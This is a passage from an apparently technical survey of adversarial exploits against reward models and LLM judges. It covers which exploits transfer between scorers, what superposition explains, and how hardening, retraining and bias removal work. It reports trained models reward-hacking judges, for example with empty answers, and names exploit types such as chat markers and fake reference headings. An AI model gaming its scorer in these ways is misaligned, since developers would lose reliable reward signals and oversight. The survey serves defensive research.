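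Several replies appeared within months. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that visible features can leak into the random version of the dataset and explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed version to exclude this explanation. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a classifier on normal images with only wrong labels, and it also did well on the original test set. He considers the experiment a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues see no conflict with their view. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because it associates green with frogs, a second model can learn that association from the error.

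Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) is the most important reply for anyone searching for exploits. He altered the attack so that it had to fool one classifier while ten separately trained copies still gave the right answer. This attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A new classifier trained on these examples learned almost nothing useful and was only 2.5% accurate on normal images. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and Nakkiran concludes that the search method determines which kind one finds. Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist too, but maintain that fixing them won't remove the vulnerability.

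Nakkiran also built a case in which no brittle features exist. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand almost any change to the pixels. But if a network was trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, pixel changes of 0.01 would alter its answer on almost any image, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Stopping the training early prevented this. People's preference labels contain mistakes too, so a reward model that fits them too closely might acquire similar errors, though nobody in this debate tested one.

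Later work suggests a mixture of the two. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. An attack that hardly changes this output exploits a bug in the original classifier. With the smallest image changes they tried on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks shifted the average output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With image changes eight times as large, only 0.2% did. Ordinary attacks therefore exploit mostly bugs when they can change the image very little, and mostly features when they can change it more.

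Crawford and colleagues also checked whether the examples withstood small crops, rotations and color changes, which are the closest image equivalent of rewording a text. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples designed not to fool the copies went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. Here the retrained copy and the small changes agree on which errors are idiosyncratic. This is reassuring because changing a text slightly takes much less compute than retraining a reward model. But Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features lie on a continuum, and their method assumes that the copies learn much the same thing.

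The features also depend on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the brittle patterns were of little use to models that learn from images without labels. They regard these patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

Some exploits against reward models resemble features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Answers that quote a named official may well be better on average in the training data, so a reward model could learn to score such quotations highly and then overrate invented ones. Triple spaces between words seem less likely to be a sign of quality in any preference dataset.

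### Exploits that are systematic for only one scorer

An exploit that doesn't transfer to other reward models can still reflect a systematic weakness, because an error specific to one model can follow a rule. Bukharin and colleagues found that the 340B Nemotron reward model overrates responses without punctuation. Their exploits for it didn't work on the 70B model, but "no punctuation" is a clear description that anyone could test on new prompts. Their search, like Nakkiran's, favoured errors that other models don't share, but nothing in it favoured errors without a pattern.

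A possible mechanism is superposition. A neural network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it must store them in overlapping directions, and activating one concept slightly activates others. Suppose that 40 unrelated concepts each overlap with "high quality" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.5 raises "high quality" by 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1, although each change alone would raise it by only 0.025.

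Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. They couldn't adjust superposition directly in a realistic network, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what causes adversarial examples.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks. In small networks trained on an artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the directions that represent concepts. Its cosine similarity to the attack found by gradient search was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes average 0. Attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the networks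 arranged their concepts differently, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were very similar. An attack that rarely transfers can therefore still be a predictable result of one network's structure.

Such an attack might still not count as a systematic weakness in the sense used here, because it may combine dozens of unrelated changes that nobody could summarize in a sentence. Stevinson and colleagues could predict it only because they knew the network's internal directions. It would look like an idiosyncratic error to someone with only black-box access.

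Whether an exploit still works after retraining also depends on how much of the reward model's training is repeated. A copy trained with a new random seed usually keeps the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues' results with ensembles suggest that such a copy shares more of the original's errors than a model with different pretraining would. An exploit that still works on the copy could therefore come from the preference data or from the pretrained model. Testing it on a reward model with different pretraining but the same preference data would help distinguish the two.

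## Training scorers on the examples a search finds

Once a search has found exploits, a developer can label them as bad and retrain the scorer on them. How much this retraining matters depends on the threat. An attacker can submit any text a search finds, but in reinforcement learning an exploit does harm only if the model being trained writes it.

### Does training reach the exploits?

There are good reasons to doubt that training scorers on these examples helps much in practice. A chatbot would almost never write the high-perplexity strings that gradient-based attacks find, or TOMPA's scrambled text. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a model for too long in their simulation, its responses met their strict criterion for an exploit on only 1.3% of test prompts.

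Li and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small model with Omni-Judge's verdicts as the reward. Chat markers fool this judge easily, but the model never wrote them. The judge rejected the empty and broken answers the model did write, so training didn't go wrong even though nobody had repaired the judge.

With Qwen3-30B as the judge, training often did go wrong. Li and colleagues compared the original judge with a hardened one, meaning one that they had retrained on exploits from their beam search. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they called it a collapse if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones:

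| Dataset and judge | Runs that collapsed | Wrong answers accepted, median run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH, hardened | 0 of 10 | 40 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K, hardened | 0 of 10 | 17 | 12.8% |

The threshold of 200 is arbitrary, and two of the three GSM8K collapses only just passed it, with 236 and 275 wrong answers. The medians, which don't depend on the threshold, fell by about four-fifths on both datasets. Accuracy is less certain, because the check only matches the known answer as text or as a number and can misclassify an answer written in another form.

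Most of the improvement came from rejecting empty answers, which the beam search can't produce. Over 20 runs, the hardened judge accepted only 74 of them, while the original judge accepted 11,594, so the hardening carried over to an exploit that the search never found. In one GSM8K run with the hardened judge, however, the model's answers still shrank to nothing by the end, although the judge rarely rewarded empty answers.

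Reward hacking also persisted when the model being trained was larger. Three MATH runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers that the judge accepted. Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger model exploits the judge less, but its median of 164 is almost the same as the small model's 168. The main difference is that none of the three runs went badly wrong, and three runs are too few to show that such runs never happen.

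A developer can therefore give less priority to exploits that a model is unlikely to write if the only goal is to prevent reward hacking, but not if the scorer is a guard that faces attackers.

### Turning exploits into training data

The usual repair has five steps:

1. Search for texts that the scorer overrates.
2. Label them as bad, usually without asking people.
3. For a judge, add each one with the verdict "No". For a reward model, pair it with an ordinary response and mark the ordinary one as preferred.
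4. Mix these with ordinary examples, so that the scorer doesn't learn to reject everything.
5. Retrain the scorer and search again.

To harden a judge, Li and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples. Half had the verdict "No" and consisted of bare exploit strings, realistic wrong answers, and exploit strings placed inside plausible solutions. The other half had the verdict "Yes" and contained the known answer after some untidy text. They made one pass through the examples and updated only a small set of added weights.

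Bukharin and colleagues take their examples from the responses the Adv-RM attacker writes during training. They keep a response if the target scores it above the target's average for ordinary responses and the two reward models disagree about it far more than usual. They pair each kept response, as the rejected one, with an ordinary response that has an above-average reward. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

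This needs no human labels, but it takes more compute than ordinary RLHF. In the reported setup, the full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, mostly because each round trains a new attacker.

REFORM, the token-by-token search of Pathmanathan and Huang, finds both bad responses that the reward model scores too high and good responses that it scores too low. To find the good responses, it reverses the search it uses for the bad ones. A language model trained on the original preferences proposes tokens, and the search picks those that lower the reward. A rewritten bad response counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one, and a rewritten good response counts if it scores below the original bad one. Pathmanathan and Huang add these failures to the training data, with the good response ranked above the bad one, and retrain the reward model from scratch.

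They do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because their earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training the most. Both datasets grew by almost exactly 10%, as they would if every selected pair produced two new ones, so it is unclear how many candidates the check for failures removed.

Tamber and colleagues don't need complete exploits. During training, they make a single small edit to each response and add a penalty to the loss:

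w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

where w sets the strength. With w = 1, a typo that raises the reward from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25, and a typo that lowers the reward costs nothing. A long search succeeds by accumulating small gains, so the penalty works against each of its steps. It also assumes that the edit never makes a response better. That is safe for typos and for unrelated sentences, but less so for masked-model swaps, which Tamber and colleagues left out of the training.

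For each response, their combined method randomly picks string edits, gradient-guided swaps or inserted sentences. It also shifts the token embeddings slightly in a direction that makes the reward model's task harder. They also tried training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, but dropped this because it did little for robustness.

### Variety against quantity

A hardened judge is useful only if it also rejects strings it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on the 265 strings from its own family, Llama, and tested it on the 572 from other families. Before training, the strings from other families flipped the judge's verdict on 30.4% of questions. After training on strings drawn from the Llama pool without selection, they flipped 32.3%, even though the judge now rejected every string in that pool.

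Li and colleagues sorted the pool's 265 strings into nine types using simple rules about their content. Two types, short ordinary fragments and one kind of chat marker, accounted for 230 of the strings, while five types had only two strings each. One of these rare types, which imitates a heading for the reference answer, caused 99% of the remaining flips on the dataset covering many subjects. Giving each type an equal share of the training examples reduced the held-out rate to 10.0% with the same 265 strings.

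They also tried smaller selections:

| Strings used in training | Questions flipped by held-out strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 5, each of a different type | 1.3% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% |
| 20, spread across types | 12.5% |
| 50, spread across types | 99.9% |
| The 10 that had worked on the most questions | 98.2% |
| The 10 phrases that Zhao and colleagues picked by hand | 15.0% |
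| All 265, equal shares for each type | 10.0% |

The judge trained on five strings did best here, but it rejected about one in six correct answers, while the other judges accepted every correct answer. Training on the 50 strings, or on only the ten most successful, made the judge far worse than no training at all. Li and colleagues point out that 41 of the 50 came from just two types. Perhaps the judge learned to recognize a few strings as wrong and to treat everything else as right, but they didn't test this.

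Each row comes from a single training run, so the differences between 4.0%, 10.0% and 12.5% could be due to chance. The conclusion that ten strings is the best number also relies on the same test results that the table reports. The gap between 4.0% and 98.2% for two sets of ten strings is much less likely to be due to chance.

However, the benefit of variety may be specific to Omni-Judge. On Qwen3-30B, hardening cut the held-out rate from 98.3% to 0.4% with strings drawn as they came and to 0.6% with equal shares. On Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR, the rate was 1% or less with any number of strings from 5 to 50. The training runs on MATH and GSM8K used the simpler recipe, so they support hardening in general but don't show whether variety helps.

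Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs to a reward model's training data worsened the language models they then trained with it. They suspect that Adv-RM's responses are too alike and that the reward model overfits to them.

### What happens to accuracy and to later training

Hardening a reward model changes its accuracy on ordinary responses only slightly. Tamber and colleagues' combined training lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks from 63.3% to 62.9%, while cutting the success rates of string edits and gradient swaps by about 30 percentage points each and barely affecting masked-model swaps. Adv-RM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.3% to 84.0%. REFORM lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7% on one safety dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs.

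REFORM's reward models also lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models when another language model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse than ordinary reward models when that model put harmful words in capitals.

The more important test is what happens to a language model trained on the repaired scores. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with their ordinary reward model and with the combined one, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,774 prompts:

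| KL penalty | Combined model preferred | Tie | Ordinary model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. The models trained with the combined reward model also drifted less from the original chatbot, measured by KL divergence per token. The judge's preference for these models suggests that they didn't drift less simply because they had learned less. The verdicts come from one LLM judge, which may share some of the reward models' errors.

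A reward model given stronger adversarial training fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than one trained without it. Language models trained on the stronger version were still about as good as those trained on the medium-strength version, so accuracy on ordinary pairs does not fully predict how well a reward model will hold up when language models are trained on it.

With Adv-RM, language models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In the simulation, the highest gold reward rose only a little. The main benefit is therefore that a developer no longer has to stop training at exactly the right moment.

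### Removing a bias without retraining

If a search has found a bias that someone can describe, there may be a cheaper repair. A reward model's last step usually multiplies its final activations, h, by a list of weights, w, and adds a constant, so r = w · h + b. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a bias from h just before this step:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as length.
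2. Average the activations of the responses with the feature and of those without it, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
4. For every new response, replace h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p.

Suppose h has two numbers, p = (1, 0), w = (0.5, 1), and b = 0. A short answer at (2, 3) scores 4, and a longer but equally good one at (6, 3) scores 6. After the removal, both are at (0, 3) and score 3.

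Fein and colleagues tested this on five reward models. One of them, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, penalized length. It scored a concise correct answer above a wrong one on 81% of school maths questions, but a wordy version of the same answer above the wrong one on only 56%. Removing the length direction raised the 56% to 76% and left the 81% almost unchanged. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this training overcorrected.

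An older reward model had the opposite bias, preferring longer answers. It chose the correct answer 50% of the time when that answer was concise and 84% when it was wordy. After the repair, it scored about 46% on both. Its preference for length had hidden its inability to tell right answers from wrong ones on this test.

The method also worked on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models, and the method reduced the effect to less than 4 points on each. The method only partly removed a preference for answers in certain positions in a list. With all three corrections, average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

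Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change w instead of h. When the last step is linear, the two approaches have the same form, since

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

BiasReducer chooses the direction and size of the correction differently. It learns a detector for each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and finds the direction in which the activations vary with the detector's output. It then makes the correction as strong as possible without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it selects up to four corrections by checking which features affect the scores most, without using data on which responses people preferred.

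The table shows average accuracy over five reward models, with the better of two retraining methods for comparison:

| Benchmark | Original | Retraining | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because people preferred the shorter response in every Arena-StyleConflict pair. A reward model that had simply switched to penalizing length would also do well, and 50.8% is about what guessing would give. RM-Bench-Hard likewise contains only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. The method also uses the benchmark's responses to select its corrections, an advantage that the retraining methods didn't have.

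### Biases that resist removal

Sycophancy is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward model then favoured that answer. Even when a model could pick the right answer by itself, it sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement had mixed effects on this and usually also reduced agreement with users who were right:

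| Reward model and dataset | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Allen Institute model, school maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The second column covers questions that the reward model would have got wrong without the user's suggestion, which is where the suggestion is most useful. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with directions that carry information about quality. They put a preference for the writing styles of particular language models in the same category, although it correlates only weakly with reward, at about 0.1 on average.

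BiasReducer's results on sycophancy look better. Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots with a corrected reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the chatbots' sycophancy at 0.04 and 0.03, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 when they were trained with the original reward model. But the ratings were already low with the original, and they don't measure whether the chatbots also agreed less with users who were right, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

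Both methods need someone to name the feature in advance. Wang and colleagues' evolutionary search produces named features, along with pairs of responses that differ in them, so it could supply the directions to remove. Neither repair study tried this. An idiosyncratic error may have no feature to name, and it's unclear whether removing one direction would be enough for TOMPA's gibberish.

### What retraining leaves open

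Training a scorer to resist one kind of edit doesn't always help it resist others. Tamber and colleagues found that training a reward model against inserted sentences also made string edits and both kinds of swap less successful. On the search-engine reranker, the same training made string edits and gradient swaps slightly more successful. Training the reranker against string edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. None of their methods fully stopped any attack that edits words or characters.

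A fresh search also still finds strings that work. Li and colleagues' repeat of their beam search on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B produced 3,954 strings that hadn't appeared the first time, and they tried these on the hardened judges:

| Hardened judge | Flipped by earlier held-out strings | Flipped by new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, strings as they came | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, equal shares | 10.0% | 12.3% |
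| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The higher rates show that the rates below 1% for the Qwen judges depended on which strings Li and colleagues tested. They don't show that the new strings are individually stronger, because these are any-of-K rates and the new pool is several times larger than the earlier one for Omni-Judge. When Li and colleagues ran the search on the hardened Qwen3-30B, they found nothing, so a developer who searched only that judge would have missed the strings that came from another model.

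Repeating the cycle might close more of these gaps, but there is little evidence that it would. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, though other kinds of exploits could remain. Li and colleagues didn't retrain on the new strings. Pathmanathan and Huang doubt that any search over texts can generate every possible failure, and suggest that guaranteed robustness would require methods that work on a model's internal representations.
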